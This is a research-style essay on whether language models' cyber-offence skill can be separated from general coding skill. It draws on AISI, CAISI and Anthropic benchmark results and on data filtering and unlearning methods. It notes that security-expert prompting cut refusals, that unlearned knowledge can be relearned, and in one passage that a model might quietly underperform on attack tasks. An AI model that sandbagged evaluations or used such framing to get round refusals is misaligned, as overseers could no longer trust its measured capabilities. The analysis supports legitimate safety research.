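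Irregular's FrontierCyber, a newer test, leaves more room for scores to rise. It has models look for previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, on medium ones from 15% to 30%, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. The older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels evidently don't match what models find difficult. Each challenge also has a concrete attack objective, so the scores still reflect both finding flaws and exploiting them.

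### The UK institute's tests

AISI has tested models' security skills since 2023, and its results let us compare growth in security with growth in software engineering. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

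Those networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but that its chances against well-defended ones were unknown.

A later version of the same model finished the network in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second network, Cooling Tower. AISI reported these results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also estimates how quickly models' time horizon for security tasks is growing. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes human experts. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

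For software engineering, AISI derived a doubling time of 4.2 months from figures published by METR, a research non-profit. A doubling time of 4.7 months multiplies the horizon by about 5.9 in a year, and one of 4.2 months by about 7.2. The two abilities have been growing at similar speeds, which could be because they are largely the same or because developers trained hard on both. The estimates are rough for long horizons, because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all of them every time.

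AISI has since built a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated research company with strong security and no planted route in. On 1 December 2026 it announced that two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that the network took five months to build and that AISI said a model solved it "the first time we used it".

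AISI's account of how the models did it fits the shared-skills argument well. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools, much as a good programmer does when tracking down a difficult bug. But the work also drew on specialist knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals, which most programmers seldom need.

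The result is limited because AISI switched off the models' safeguards and one of the operating system's protections, and no human team was defending the network. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the older model failed in the same general setting, so these conditions alone don't explain the success.

### Models with uneven skills

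The close fit between software and security scores does not hold on ExploitBench, which tests how well models attack a browser engine. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview score nearly the same on rewriting software, at 78.0% and 80.1%. GPT-5.5 is 5 points ahead on capture-the-flag challenges but more than 16 points behind on ExploitBench, at 40.7% against 57.2%.

If the shared-skills argument is right, this kind of skill should be the easiest to separate. A lower score may not mean less ability, though. CAISI turned off both models' external filters for these tests but left their trained refusals in place, and a model that refuses some steps will score below what it can do.

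Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a more striking case. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported that its general scores typically matched or trailed those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest models at the time. In the British and American institutes' joint test of its security skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and never took full control of the browser engine. The leading US models scored about 76% and took full control in an average of 20 of the 41 cases.

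If Kimi K3 really was close to the best models in everything else, it is good evidence that general usefulness can be separated from skill at exploitation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a possible cause. A US official had accused Moonshot of distillation, training its model on the outputs of an Anthropic one. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for attacks, so those outputs would have included plenty of programming but little exploitation. This explanation is speculative, but training on filtered outputs could plausibly produce a capable model with a gap in its security skills.

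Kimi K3's general scores may overstate its ability, however. Clark noticed signs of brittleness in the model, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is a recent precedent. It was about as capable as US models released two months earlier on tests that its developer chose, but it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's tests, some of which were private. If Kimi K3's general ability was overstated in a similar way, part of its apparent weakness in security is a general weakness.

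Kimi K3's results on The Last Ones support that reading. It averaged 17 steps and finished once in ten attempts, slightly further than the 16 steps AISI had recorded for Opus 4.6, a model released five months earlier. AISI estimates that the best models with public weights usually trail leading closed models in security skills by 4 to 7 months. Kimi K3 is therefore about where one would expect on a long attack that mixes many skills, and the large gap is in the hardest kind of exploitation.

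### Different scores for finding, attacking and repairing

BountyBench tests detection, exploitation and patching on the same 40 flaws in real software. In its 2025 results, agents were far better at repairing flaws they were told about than at detecting flaws without help, so their general coding skill did not make them equally good at every security task.

Most of the difference between detection and exploitation comes from how much the agent knows at the start. Zhang and colleagues varied this by giving agents no hint, then the general type of flaw, then the title of the original report, and finally the whole report. Agents succeeded more often as the hints became more informative. An agent that fails with no hint but succeeds with the full report evidently understands the flaw once it knows where to look, so it lacks a way to search.

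The software around the model made an even bigger difference to patching. The o3 model patched 90% of the flaws when it ran in OpenAI's Codex, but 35% in Zhang and colleagues' simpler agent. Its exploitation scores were much closer, at 47.5% and 37.5%. This is probably because Codex has special tools for reading and editing files, which help with repairs more than with attacks. An organisation can therefore make an agent better at defence than at offence without changing the model, but anyone who has the model can put different software around it.

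Refusals also affected the scores. The o3 model refused 14.1% of the time in Codex and 0.37% in the simpler agent, whose instructions described it as a security expert working on a bug bounty. A difference between two security scores can come from the instructions, the tools or the model, and the scores alone don't show which.

The ranking of the three skills has changed since 2025. Exploitation was the middle score on BountyBench for OpenAI's Codex agents and for Claude Code, and many of the benchmark's flaws could be exploited with little more than an understanding of the bug. Agents could not yet carry out full attacks on protected software. Cheng and colleagues found that only models from Opus 4.6 (February 2026) onward made any progress beyond triggering the flaws in the browser engine. A few months later, Mythos Preview completed about half of the attacks. Exploitation, the skill that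 looked most separate from ordinary programming, has improved very quickly in models that were also getting better at ordinary programming.

### Small models and large budgets

AISLE, a security start-up, claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, recognising those flaws takes much less general ability than the publicity suggested. But these models had already been shown the right piece of code, and choosing that piece is a large part of finding a flaw.

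Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of which contain flaws, and a small model and a second model each catch 9 of the 10. If they were tested only on flawed functions, one at a time, they would look equally good. But if the small model also wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions, it will report about 500 false flaws, and somebody will have to check more than 50 reports for each real one. If the second model wrongly flags only 0.1%, it will report about 10 false flaws, and a person could check the whole list in a day or two.

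A second program can do some of the checking, and small models are cheap enough to run many times. AISLE's claim therefore makes finding flaws look harder to restrict. A developer who weakened a large model's ability to recognise flaws would gain little if people could use a small model to recognise the same flaws and do the searching themselves.

A model can also gain security knowledge without growing larger. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model with 8 billion weights that its developers trained specifically on security. It scored 75.3% on one security test and was competitive with much larger models on several others. This separates the abilities in one direction, by adding security knowledge to a model of modest general ability. Developers who want a safer agent need the reverse, a generally capable model with little security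 skill. Tests of knowledge are also weak evidence of how well a model finds flaws in unfamiliar code.

The amount of text an agent can read and write per task can affect its security performance as much as the model it uses. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research in which GPT-5.3 Codex could use up to two million tokens, or chunks of text, per task. It succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, that task length rose to 10.5 hours, which is 3.4 times as long, or about 1.8 doublings. Lyptus put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months, so the larger token budget raised performance by about as much as ten months of progress (1.8 × 5.7).

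Mythos Preview's seven-month lead is smaller than that. Comparisons between models are fair only if each gets a similar budget and similar software, and pooling benchmarks from several laboratories can't fully guarantee this. For the same reason, a developer who appears to have lowered a model's security skill should test it again with a larger budget.

### What the evidence from people adds

The limited evidence from humans suggests that finding security flaws is partly a specialist skill. In a 2013 study of security code review by Edmundson and colleagues, reviewers' experience reportedly did not predict how many flaws they found. This suggests that practice at programming doesn't automatically make people better at finding flaws. Votipka's interviews suggest a possible reason, because the hackers' main advantage over the testers was experience of finding vulnerabilities.

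Years of experience are a poor measure of ability, though, because someone can program for a whole career without becoming very good at it. People also specialise because their time is limited, and a programmer who spends her days building payroll software has little left for reading old vulnerability reports. A language model can learn from both the payroll code and the reports in the same training run, so programming skill and security skill may go together more in models than in people.

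### The missing tests of authorisation gaps

Almost none of this evidence is about authorisation gaps. CyberGym counts a success when the program crashes. ExploitBench covers a browser engine. ExploitGym covers the same engine, the Linux kernel and other programs, and tests for attacks that make them run the attacker's code. These are mainly tests of memory errors. A server that shows one customer another customer's invoices doesn't crash or run an attacker's code, so tests like these would miss it.

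Such gaps would mostly appear in web applications, which make up a small part of Epoch's pool. CVE-Bench, one of the benchmarks in that pool, has 40 web applications. BountyBench is also useful because it includes missing permission checks such as the one in Lunary, but its 40 flaws are spread over 27 types of weakness, so it has too few of any one type to score that type separately.

Benchmark designers have good reasons to prefer memory errors. A program can confirm a crash, but confirming an authorisation gap requires somebody to write down who should have access to what. CAISI's software tests don't make up for this, because they score a program on whether it works.

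The seven-month lead and the browser-engine results therefore come mostly from the skills that ordinary agents are least likely to use by accident. An agent compiling a sales report doesn't need to take over a browser, but it may well notice a missing permission check. Nobody has yet published a test of how often models of different general ability notice such gaps without being told to look.

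## What models can do when security tasks are left out of training

A direct test of whether a developer can keep programming skill and security skill apart would be to train two models that differ only in whether they practise security tasks. No developer has published such a comparison, and comparing finished models can't answer the question. Anthropic says it deliberately kept security tasks out of the training of several models it released in 2026. The nearest substitute for the direct test is to compare those models' scores with the scores of the company's Mythos models, which are better known for hacking.

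### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and attributed its security skill to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. Beren Millidge, a researcher who trains language models, wrote on his blog that he thought the skill more likely came from reinforcement learning in which Anthropic had the model practice attacking and defending software. He called the idea highly speculative and said he had no inside information.

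One of Millidge's arguments is that security suits this kind of training almost perfectly. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score each attempt, and checking whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one. There is also plenty of open-source software online to practise on. Anthropic had already built isolated environments for its coding agents to practise in, and it regularly tested its models' hacking skills for safety reasons. Millidge thought it could have turned those tests into training tasks with little extra work.

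He also argued that a sudden jump in a model's scores in one subject usually means the developer trained it on that subject, as had happened with competition mathematics and programming the year before. In his experience, making a model larger and training it on more text improves it moderately at everything, but Mythos Preview improved enormously at security, a good deal at programming and less at most other things.

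The scores show a large jump in exploit-building ability alongside a small rise in general ability. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* puts Mythos Preview at 158.3 on Anthropic's general index and Opus 4.8 at 155.5. On a test of attacks against the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview built a full working exploit 70.8% of the time, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

However, long tasks magnify small differences. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 88.6% of the time will complete about 9% of its attacks, while one that gets each step right 98.3% of the time will complete about 71%. The two would score only about ten points apart on a test of single steps. A spike in exploitation can therefore appear without special practice. But the second model makes about a seventh as many mistakes per step, which is a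 bigger improvement than Mythos Preview shows on most general tests, so this example only partly rebuts Millidge's argument.

Opus 4.8 is also an awkward baseline for measuring the jump, because Anthropic kept security tasks out of its training and had tried to reduce the security skills of its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Some of the jump may come from these limits on the Opus models.

AISI, the British institute, agreed with Anthropic's explanation after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. AISI took this as a sign that hacking skill is a by-product of better autonomy, reasoning and coding. The result makes it unlikely that Mythos Preview depended on something only Anthropic had. It doesn't rule out security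 training, because both companies could have done it, and they had good reason to if Millidge is right about how easy it is.

Millidge's explanation overlaps with the shared-skills argument. In reinforcement learning, a model can't learn from a task it never succeeds at, and he thought Mythos Preview's coding skill gave it the first successes it needed. On this view, once a model has enough general ability, practice on security tasks can quickly make it a capable attacker. Leaving that practice out would give real protection, but only until somebody else supplied it. Millidge expected that developers could bring existing open models to a similar level within a year, by April 2027. Kimi K3, the open model that AISI and CAISI tested in the summer, was still far behind at exploitation.

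### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic says it avoided training Opus 5, released in July 2026, on security tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. It made a similar statement about Sonnet 5, a smaller model from June. In each case, it attributes any security skill the model has to general improvement.

Anthropic left practice on security tasks out of Opus 5's training, but probably kept most of the text about security. The model was trained on text from the internet, private datasets and material written by other models. Anthropic mentions removing duplicates and classifying the data, but does not mention removing text about security. The training data therefore presumably included thousands of vulnerability reports and the patches that followed them, and some of the model-written material may have come from models that were good at security.

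It is also hard to separate security training from ordinary coding. Programmers often add missing permission checks or fix crashes caused by oversized input, and training exercises based on that work could count as either. Anthropic has not explained how it classifies such exercises. If Opus 5 practised on many that were classed as ordinary coding, it still had some security training.

### Anthropic's security tests

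Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on five tests of security skill, with its external safeguards switched off. Mythos 5, released in June 2026, is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public with stricter filters. On one test, ExploitGym, Opus 5 improved substantially on Opus 4.8 and approached Mythos 5 when each attempt had a two-hour limit. The table below covers the other four.

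OSS-Fuzz is the only one of the five that tests discovery. It is named after a Google project that feeds malformed data to open-source programs to see whether they crash. Anthropic's version uses about 830 entry points, the places where data enters a program, from 228 projects. The model receives an up-to-date copy of the program and one entry point, with no hint about what might be wrong. Scores start at 0.2 for causing a memory error, which shows that the model has found a flaw. They rise with each further degree of control, up to 1.0 for a full exploit, in which the model decides what the program does next.

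In the Firefox 147 test, the model starts with 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found in that version. It must choose a promising group and use it to build an attack that copies a secret file. The test runs the part of the browser that executes web-page code without the protections that normally surround it, so a successful attack would not be enough to break into a real user's browser. Each model makes 250 attempts, and an attempt that gains only partial control earns half credit.

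ExploitBench is the browser-engine test on which Mythos Preview had already stood out. For each of 41 known flaws, it awards up to 16 points for progress towards a full attack. Anthropic ran the test ten times on each flaw, for 410 runs in all. In half of the runs, the test software prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early.

Irregular's CyScenarioBench focuses more on planning and carrying out a whole attack than on any single flaw. The model must attack a simulated network in several stages, each of which depends on the last. It has to recover from errors and deal with monitoring that responds to its actions and with simulated employees, some more careful than others. Irregular wrote the scenarios from scratch and keeps them private. Anthropic used nine of them.

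The last column of the table gives Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 as a percentage of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. On Firefox, for example, Opus 5 scored 43.6 points higher than Opus 4.8, which is 55% of the 79.6-point gap.

| Test and what it counts | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any flaw found | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 97% |
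| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147: full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Anthropic's documents give conflicting values for the first Opus 4.8 figure. According to the Opus 5 system card, Opus 4.8 found a flaw in 38.5% of targets, and R&D World, citing the Opus 4.8 card, gives a matching failure rate of 61.5%. Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 instead list 61.5% as the success rate. The higher figure is more likely to be correct, because Sonnet 5 found flaws in 54.5% of targets and Anthropic ranked it slightly below Opus 4.8 on this test. The choice makes little difference to the last column, since Opus 5 closed at least 97% of the gap either way.

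Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but substantially worse at exploiting them. If that is right, leaving security practice out of training reduced Opus 5's ability to exploit vulnerabilities much more than its ability to find them, which is roughly what we would expect from the shared-skills argument.

### How firm is the contrast?

Anthropic's conclusion about exploitation is better supported than its conclusion about discovery. The two models produced only 17 full exploits on OSS-Fuzz, split 4 to 13, so that difference could be due to luck. If each exploit were equally likely to come from either model, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 5% of the time. The gap on Firefox is far too large to be explained by luck.

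The Firefox scores also show that Opus 5 fell behind Mythos 5 mainly in completing attacks. Opus 5 gained at least partial control in 218 of its 250 attempts, close to Mythos 5's 225. Of the attempts that got that far, Mythos 5 completed 221 (98%), Opus 5 completed 131 (60%), and Opus 4.8 completed about 13%. Anthropic reads the similar partial scores as further evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. But the test gives every model the crashes at the start, so gaining partial control is an early stage of exploiting a vulnerability rather than part of finding one.

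Giving up too soon does not seem to be the main reason. On ExploitBench, prompting Opus 5 to keep trying raised its average from 9.62 points to 10.14. Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 without such prompting.

The near tie on discovery is harder to trust, because scores on OSS-Fuzz may have reached a ceiling. Mythos Preview found flaws in 76.7% of targets, Opus 5 in 79.4% and Mythos 5 in 80.0%. Anthropic's next and stronger model, Mythos 5.1, scored 78.7% in September, even though it produced 17 full exploits, more than any of the other three. The remaining targets may have no flaws that a model could find in this test, in which case two models with quite different skill at discovery could get about the same score.

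CVE Rediscovery, a test released with Mythos 5.2 in November, supports that suspicion. It measures how many of 1,829 published flaws a model can find. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5, released in September, found 81.3%. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), Mythos 5.2 found 14.4% more than Mythos 5.1, which puts the older model at about 78%. The best models evidently still differ in how well they find flaws when a test is hard enough to show it. Part of the difference could be memory, though, because a model may remember some flaws that were public before its training ended.

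Results outside the laboratory support the same conclusion. An engineer at Mozilla said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery results in successive searches of Firefox, even though each earlier search had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, and the engineer's statement comes from a product launch, but it still suggests that discovery had not levelled off.

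Anthropic has not published a CVE Rediscovery score for Opus 5 alongside these, so Opus 5 could have been much worse than Mythos 5 at finding flaws even though OSS-Fuzz did not show it.

### The simulated networks

AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks, and Anthropic included the findings in the system card. The networks contain weaknesses common in real organisations, including outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Some of these closely resemble the authorisation gap. A configuration error can give an account access that the owner never intended, and a reused password lets the wrong person pass a check that is working properly.

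Opus 5 did about as well as the Mythos models at attacking test networks. It took over The Last Ones, a simulated company network, in 8 of 10 attempts, which AISI judged comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Doing Life is a newer, similar network with some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine, and no model had completed all 23 of its steps. Opus 5's best attempt reached step 22, one further than either Mythos model, but it completed fewer steps on average. On Cooling Tower, an industrial control network that only Mythos Preview had finished, Opus 5 averaged more steps than Mythos 5 and fewer than Mythos Preview.

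If an agent can get this far without security practice, leaving it out of training will do little to prevent overreach. The finding also fits the sales report's suggestion that permission flaws would be the hardest for a developer to keep an agent from finding.

This evidence is still indirect. AISI did not report how the models fared on each type of weakness, so the parity might come from the outdated software rather than the configuration errors. Ten attempts are also too few to rule out a substantial difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, since a model that succeeds in 8 of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%. As in AISI's earlier tests, nobody was defending the networks.

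However, Opus 5 trailed Mythos 5 by 13 points on CyScenarioBench, which also involves moving through a network in stages. The monitoring may explain this, because it responds to the model's actions in CyScenarioBench but only records them in AISI's networks. But the benchmark mainly rewards planning, keeping to constraints and recovering from mistakes, which are general agentic skills that Opus 5 should not have needed security training to acquire. Either the benchmark's nine challenges are too few to be reliable, or Opus 5's weakness extended beyond specialist knowledge of attacks.

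### What the omission did not prevent

Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 received no deliberate security training, so comparing them avoids the question of how Anthropic trained the Mythos models. Their scores still differ widely. On ExploitBench, Sonnet 5 produced 0 full exploits, Opus 4.8 produced 2 and Opus 5 produced 99. In the same order, they succeeded in 0%, 8.8% and 52.4% of attempts on Firefox, and completed 3.3%, 24.4% and 33.7% of the challenges on CyScenarioBench.

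The firmest result in the comparison is that the three models' ability to exploit flaws rose steeply with their general capability, even though Anthropic followed the same stated policy for all of them. Unless Opus 5's coding training had far more security work hidden in it than the other two models' did, general improvement was enough to raise the rate of full exploits on ExploitBench from almost zero to roughly one in four runs.

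The result also makes Anthropic's disputed account of Mythos Preview more believable than it was in April, when Millidge was writing, though it doesn't show how Anthropic actually trained that model. About three months after Mythos Preview appeared, Opus 5 matched much of its performance without security practice. Opus 5 averaged 10.14 points on ExploitBench, compared with 9.90 for Mythos Preview, and found flaws in slightly more OSS-Fuzz targets. AISI judged the two similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks. Opus 5 was behind on full exploits, with 4 against Mythos Preview's 12 on OSS-Fuzz and 52.4% against 70.8% on Firefox.

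Sonnet 5's score on CyberGym, the test of triggering old flaws, does not fit the trend. It succeeded on 52.7% of tasks, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, succeeded on 65.2%. With about 1,500 tasks, chance can't account for the drop, and Anthropic gives no explanation. Yet Sonnet 5 beat Sonnet 4.6 on OSS-Fuzz, ExploitBench and Firefox. A newer model can therefore get worse at one security task while improving at others, which is a reason to be cautious about judging security skill from a single test.

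### Why Opus 5 lagged at exploitation

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are tempting to compare because their general ability is so similar. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the system card, that Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's general index and Fable 5 scored 161. If the two models differed only in their practice on security tasks, Anthropic would have lowered skill at exploitation without reducing general usefulness, which is close to the separation that defenders want.

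Mowshowitz attributes the gap partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid the training. That explanation works only if Mythos 5 was trained on security tasks. When Anthropic launched Opus 5, it said it had kept security tasks out of the training of that model and Opus 4.8, but it did not say how it had trained Mythos 5. Its account of Mythos Preview makes the explanation harder to accept. If that model's skill came from general gains, and Mythos 5 acquired its skill in the same way, then something else must have caused the gap. If Mythos 5 was trained on security tasks, then Millidge's guess was right about at least one Mythos model.

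Model size is the most obvious alternative explanation. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which suggests it is smaller, though prices also reflect other things. Mowshowitz suspects that extra size helps more with the most complex and dangerous tasks than with everyday ones. If so, two models could tie on a general index and still differ at building long attacks. This would also explain the CyScenarioBench result, which a lack of security knowledge does not explain well.

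The general index may also hide differences, because a single number can't show where each model is strong. In Anthropic's tests of AI research skill, Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 at speeding up a demanding calculation and at training a simulated four-legged robot. It did worse at forecasting and at writing a compiler, where it passed 80.9% of the hard tests, compared with 85.3% for Mythos 5. Writing a compiler and building an exploit both take long, exact work on low-level software. Part of the exploitation gap might therefore come from a difference in this kind of programming, which the index barely measures.

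The tests also may not have drawn out everything Opus 5 could do. Anthropic switched off the external filters, but the model kept its training to avoid helping with misuse, and the company says Opus 5 cooperates with misuse less than any other model it tested. A model trained this way may put less effort into an attack without openly refusing. The prompts on ExploitBench would catch a model that stops early, but not one that keeps working with little effort.

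### Opus 5.5 catches up

In July, Mowshowitz wrote about Opus 5 that he expected keeping a model smaller and leaving out security training to help only for a short time. Mythos 5.1 moved further ahead of Opus 5 on 1 September, completing 98% of the Firefox attempts and 222 of the 410 ExploitBench runs, compared with Opus 5's 99. On 22 September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and reported that it met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every security test in its system card.

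In two months, the Opus line had gone from well behind Mythos at exploitation to level with it. That weakens the argument that model size explains the gap, unless Opus 5.5 is much larger than Opus 5. Mythos 5.2 did not clearly regain the lead. Anthropic calls it its most capable model for security engineering, but Mediasat points to a footnote in which the company rates it roughly on par with Opus 5.5 on its tests other than CVE Rediscovery.

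Some of those tests can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz describes ExploitBench as essentially saturated, meaning that models score close to the maximum. Scores on ExploitGym have more room to rise. Mythos 5.2 built working attacks for 341 of the 869 flaws in that test, though some of the rest may be impossible to exploit.

What Opus 5.5 shows about training depends on whether Anthropic trained it on security tasks. In the summary of the Opus 5 system card, the paragraph on security began with a statement that Anthropic had not specifically trained the model for such work. The matching paragraph for Opus 5.5 has no such statement, but this is only weak evidence that Anthropic changed its training, because a company can drop a sentence for many reasons.

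If Anthropic continued to leave security tasks out of training, then general improvement closed the exploitation gap in about two months, and the omission caused at most a short delay. If Anthropic instead began to include them, the jump from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would be the best evidence so far for Millidge's view that practice makes the difference. It would also mean that Opus 5 already had considerable latent exploitation skill, which some practice was enough to bring out.

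Anthropic could test which explanation is closer to the truth by training one copy of Opus 5 briefly on security tasks and a second copy for just as long on ordinary programming, then running both on Firefox 147 and CVE Rediscovery. If the first copy caught up with Mythos 5 and the second did not, the missing practice would explain most of the gap. If neither improved, size or some other difference between the models would be the better explanation.

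## Removing security skill from a model

Anthropic left practice on security tasks out of several models' training, but their training data probably still included thousands of texts about security. A developer could go further and try to remove the knowledge itself. Researchers have tried filtering security text out of the training data, adjusting a finished model so that it fails at security questions, and confining security knowledge to parts of the network that a developer can delete. These methods can lower a model's score on a security quiz almost to chance with little harm to its general knowledge. The main experiments did not test whether the models could still find flaws in code.

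### Filtering the training data

To filter training data, a developer uses a classifier to mark the documents about security, discards them, and trains the model on the rest. The model never sees the discarded text, so no prompt can draw it out later.

The strongest results are for medicine and biology. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical material from the training data of models of many sizes. They report that the largest model needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to reach a given level in medicine as it would have without the filter. Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents preserved more of the models' other knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a model with 6.9 billion weights whose training data was filtered to remove hazardous biology. The model resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training,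 on 305 million tokens, meant to restore what the filter had kept out.

These results may not carry over to security. A model that has never read about a drug can't work out the right dose by reasoning alone, because the dose depends on facts about the body that it can't observe. But the evidence for a missing permission check is in the code, which an agent can read.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) includes security among the subjects removed from training. The models had up to 5 billion weights and were trained on web pages, code and scientific papers. The security material removed was a set of papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. Filtering made the models worse at predicting text on the removed subjects, and the effect grew with model size. But ordinary code stayed in the training data, with 2.4 billion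 tokens of it in one run, compared with 40 million tokens of security papers. A model trained this way may know little about published attacks and still be able to read a program and notice a missing check. A developer who wants a coding agent can't remove the code as well.

Filtering also depends on accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Using it meant losing more than 8% of the training data. Security would probably be harder to label because so much of it is mixed into everyday programming.

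Filtering achieves little if the classifier misses much of the material it is meant to remove. When Roland and colleagues left half of their data unlabelled, the filtered models predicted the subjects meant to be removed as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. Even a well-filtered model can learn the material later, and they expect that anyone with enough data and computing power could partly recover what was removed.

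### Unlearning

Unlearning starts from a trained model. The developer supplies one set of text to forget and another to retain, then adjusts the weights until the model fails on the first and behaves as before on the second.

Much of this research uses a test of hazardous knowledge from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The security part, WMDP-Cyber, covers the stages of an attack, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of it, with most emphasis on finding flaws and building attacks. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

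The unlearning method published with the benchmark, RMU, acts on the model's internal activity. As a model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for later layers to use. RMU picks one layer and changes the weights to minimise a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, give the loss in this form:

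- loss = forget + α × retain
- forget = the average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the security text
- retain = the average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the ordinary text

Here h(x) is the list of numbers that the adjusted model produces for a piece of text x, and h₀(x) is the original model's list. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences. u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push along it, and α sets how strongly to protect ordinary behaviour. The forget term is small when security text produces meaningless numbers, which give later layers nothing useful to work on. The retain term is small when ordinary text produces the same numbers as before.

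Suppose each list had only two numbers. If a security sentence produces (3, 4) and the target is (0, 8), the numbers differ by 3 and 4, so the forget term is 3² + 4² = 25. If an ordinary sentence used to produce (1, 2) and now produces (1, 3), the retain term is 1. With α set to 20, that change adds 20 to the loss, almost as much as the forget term, so training pushes strongly to reverse it.

An early version of the method used a direction meant to represent ignorance instead of a random one. Li and colleagues found it by comparing the model's activity when a prompt described it as a novice at, say, penetration testing with its activity when described as an expert. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, this cut the WMDP-Cyber score from 42.9% to 24.9%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Scores in college computer science held up well, but those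 in introductory computer security, which defenders need, fell steeply.

Easley and Farquhar (2026) report a cleaner result in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, sharply reducing a model's accuracy on WMDP-Cyber with negligible loss on general computing questions. They trained a classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise requests that call for unwanted knowledge, then adjusted the model so that those requests looked ordinary to the classifier. Because the method changes how the model interprets a request, the knowledge itself may still be in the weights.

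Unlearning can also badly damage a model's general abilities. Jin and colleagues tested nine methods for removing security knowledge from three open models. On every model, five of the methods cut at least one of four general test scores by more than half. One of the five lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score only from 82.4% to 78.6%, but lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 85.8% to zero. A developer who checked only MMLU would have thought the model was nearly unharmed. None of the four general tests involved coding, so even methods that did well on them could have damaged programming skill undetected.

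The other common failure is relearning, in which someone with the model's weights teaches it the removed material again. Li and colleagues found that an automated search for prompts could not extract an answer from an unlearned model in 2,500 steps, when fewer than 50 had been enough before unlearning. But they acknowledged that their method did not prevent relearning.

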